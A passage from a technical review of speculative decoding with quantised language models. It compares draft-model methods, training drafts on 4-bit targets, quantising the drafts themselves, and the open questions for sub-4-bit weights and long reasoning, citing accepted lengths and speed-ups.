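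The three-model system was 1.31 times as fast as the best EAGLE-2 setting, but it needs memory for an 8-billion-parameter model and starts more slowly because that model also has to process the prompt. The drafting models took 76 milliseconds on average to process it, compared with 6 for EAGLE-2. The system saves about 3 milliseconds per token, so it makes up for the slower start after about 22 tokens.

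With a better draft model, the intermediate model helped much less. On Llama-3.3-70B, EAGLE-3 with four passes averaged about 98 tokens per second, and the three-model system averaged 100. No 8B model was available in the Llama 3.3 series, so the intermediate model came from the older Llama 3.1 series. A closer match might have increased the speed more.

Newer draft models also need fewer candidates. In *Teaching Diffusion to Speculate Left-to-Right* (2026), a draft model that proposes a block of 16 tokens at once had an accepted length of 3.32 and a speed-up of 2.59 times on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. EAGLE-2, with 60 candidates, had an accepted length of 2.85 and a speed-up of 1.45 times. These results compare drafting methods rather than weight precisions, but 16 tokens is well below the estimated limit of 41 for 4-bit weights. The conflict Zhang's team found in 2025 should therefore be milder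 with current block draft models, at least for a single user.

### Training the draft on the quantised model

A developer can also train the draft on the quantised target, so that it learns from the model it will serve. Alibaba's MNN team tested how much this helps in the *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026). MNN-Pocket is a 300-million-parameter model for phones, with a 4-bit version (W4A16) that takes 173 MB. The team trained one block draft on the 16-bit model and another on the 4-bit model, using the same prompts, and measured accepted lengths with greedy decoding:

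| Draft's precision | Draft trained on | Target | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | HumanEval | MT-Bench | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16-bit model | 16-bit | 5.34 | 4.59 | 5.83 | 3.55 | 4.67 |
| 16-bit | 16-bit model | 4-bit | 5.30 | 4.49 | 5.75 | 3.62 | 4.65 |
| 16-bit | 4-bit model | 4-bit | 5.34 | 4.55 | 5.82 | 3.70 | 4.70 |
| 4-bit | 16-bit model | 4-bit | 5.16 | 4.37 | 5.65 | 3.50 | 4.54 |
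| 4-bit | 4-bit model | 4-bit | 5.22 | 4.47 | 5.76 | 3.65 | 4.63 |

Quantising the target without changing the draft lowered the average by 0.4%. Training the draft on the 4-bit model raised the average by 1.1%, or by 2.0% if the draft was also in 4 bits. The team considered the mismatch acceptable and released the draft trained on the 16-bit model.

This is a favourable case because the team had trained the 4-bit model to match the 16-bit one on its own answers, so the two are probably closer than an original model and an ordinary 4-bit version of it. They averaged 49.6 and 50.0 on 11 benchmarks, although the GSM8K score fell from 54.4 to 52.8.

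The same report shows that accepted length alone is a poor guide to speed. With the 4-bit draft and target, the accepted length was about 4.6 on both an iPad Pro and an Android phone chip, but drafting made generation 1.65 times as fast on the iPad and only 1.15 times as fast on the phone. By Zhang's formula, a round took as long as about 2.8 ordinary steps on the iPad and 4.0 on the phone. Chat answers, with an accepted length of about 3.5, were therefore generated 26% faster on the iPad but 12% slower on the phone.

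Results for larger models also suggest that a draft need not come from the quantised target. Nvidia's *NarrowSpec* trained DFlash drafts on their targets' answers and compared them with drafts released by other groups. For a Qwen3-8B target in NVFP4, the released DFlash draft had an accepted length of 4.30, the same as Nvidia's own. A released EAGLE-3 draft did much worse than Nvidia's version (2.85 against 3.58), but the training data also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the target's precision.

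The serving software can matter more than either. Acceptance for Nvidia's DFlash draft fell from 4.30 to 3.89 when the researchers moved it to an older graphics card with an FP8 target. FP8 has more bits than the original target's NVFP4, so the change in precision alone should not have lowered acceptance. The attention software and cache format had also changed, and the draft had been trained on answers from the original set-up.

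vLLM's developers advise generating the training answers with the exact target that the draft will serve, with the same chat template and thinking mode. The advice costs little to follow, but the subject matter of the answers seems to matter more than the bit-width of the model that wrote them. Dashore and colleagues trained one draft on public conversations alone and another on a mixture of those and simulated customer conversations. The accepted length was 3.66 for the first and 4.29 for the second, a gap of 17%, compared with the 1% or 2% in MNN-Pocket.

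The quantised version of a very large model may be the only one that fits on the available machine, which is a practical reason to train the draft on it. Li, Li and colleagues, in *EAGLE3 Speculative Decoding on AMD Instinct GPUs*, trained an EAGLE-3 draft directly on an MXFP4 version of MiniMax-M3, which has about 420 billion parameters. With three drafted tokens, the accepted length averaged 2.80 tokens over 11 kinds of task, ranging from 2.01 on role-play to 3.32 on programming. They did not test a draft trained on the original model, so the result shows that training on the quantised version works, but not that it works better. On an 8-bit version of the same model, vLLM's developers measured a speed-up of up to 2.09 times with a different EAGLE-3 draft.

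### Quantising the draft as well

Zhang's team kept the draft in 16 bits for two reasons. Most of the drafting time goes on the output matrix and the conversion of logits to probabilities, which the team considered unsuitable for quantisation. Zhao and colleagues had also found that GPTQ substantially lowered a draft's acceptance. Quantising the draft did less harm in newer work. Rounding the MNN-Pocket drafts to 4 bits reduced the accepted length by 1.5% to 2.4%, and the reduction was only slightly larger for the drafts in *NarrowSpec*, even with the output matrix rounded too.

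The draft's share of the round explains why quantisation sped up Nvidia's full-width draft but not the quarter-width one. The full-width draft took 26% of the round's time, so quantisation had to shorten drafting by only about 9% to make up for the extra rejections. The quarter-width draft took 17%, so quantisation had to shorten drafting by about 20%, but very small matrix multiplications hardly get faster in 4 bits and converting the activations takes extra time. On a machine with slower memory, the draft usually takes a larger share of the round and quantising it might help more, but Nvidia tested this only on its B200, a data-centre card.

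The evidence for 8-bit drafts is harder to interpret. Dashore and colleagues report that quantising their draft to FP8 raised throughput from 6.07 to 6.54 requests per second, but the faster configuration also has an FP8 target. Without any drafting, moving the target to FP8 raised throughput by 7.6%, almost the same as the 7.7% here, so quantising the draft may have contributed nothing. The draft was trained on the 16-bit model's answers, yet its accepted length stayed at 3.80 when both models moved to 8 bits.

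Li and colleagues at AMD measured speed-ups of 1.76 to 2.00 with an FP8 draft model for an MXFP4 version of Kimi-K2.5, and 1.69 to 1.90 with a 16-bit draft. The two sets of measurements used different versions of vLLM, so Li and colleagues warn against attributing the difference to precision.

### Fewer than 4 bits and long reasoning

None of these studies tests a target with weights below 4 bits. The triangle inequality allows a larger fall in acceptance at lower precision, up to 22 percentage points for Unsloth's 3-bit Q2_K_XL file. The actual fall is unknown, especially for draft models that read the target's activations, because the limit does not apply to them.

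Long reasoning is also largely untested. The MNN team stopped every answer at 256 tokens, including those to AIME problems, and Nvidia's main test stopped at 4,096. The AMD draft's accepted length stayed nearly constant as the prompt grew from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens (2.69 and 2.65), but that test didn't cover continuing a long chain of thought written by the quantised model. Zhao and colleagues came closest by testing a reasoning model as a 4-bit target, but their draft shared the target's weights.

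Reasoning models also usually sample their tokens, while most of these tests use greedy decoding. In *NarrowSpec*, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the full-width DFlash draft's accepted length on Qwen3-8B from 4.30 to 2.82. This drop is far larger than any these studies attribute to quantisation.

A damaged target might even accept more tokens, because repetitive text is easy to predict. Huang and Wen (2026) used no draft model in *Quasar*, which is a different paper from the *QUASAR* on training quantised models. Instead, their program finds an earlier passage that matches the latest text and proposes the tokens that followed it. With Qwen3-8B and greedy decoding, the accepted length was 1.33 for the 16-bit target and 1.40 for a W8A8 one. They take this as evidence that 8 bits preserve enough precision to recognise correct tokens. But copying earlier text also works better when the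 target repeats itself more. The difference is small and 8-bit models rarely loop, so repetition may not be the cause here. At 2 bits, where loops are common, a rising accepted length could be a sign of failure.

Tokens per second can also overstate how much sooner a reasoning model finishes its answer. Lotfi and colleagues found that 3-bit AWQ made R1-Qwen-7B's reasoning 23% longer. If quantisation and drafting together tripled that model's speed per token, it would finish an answer only about 2.4 times as fast as the original, and more of its answers would be wrong.
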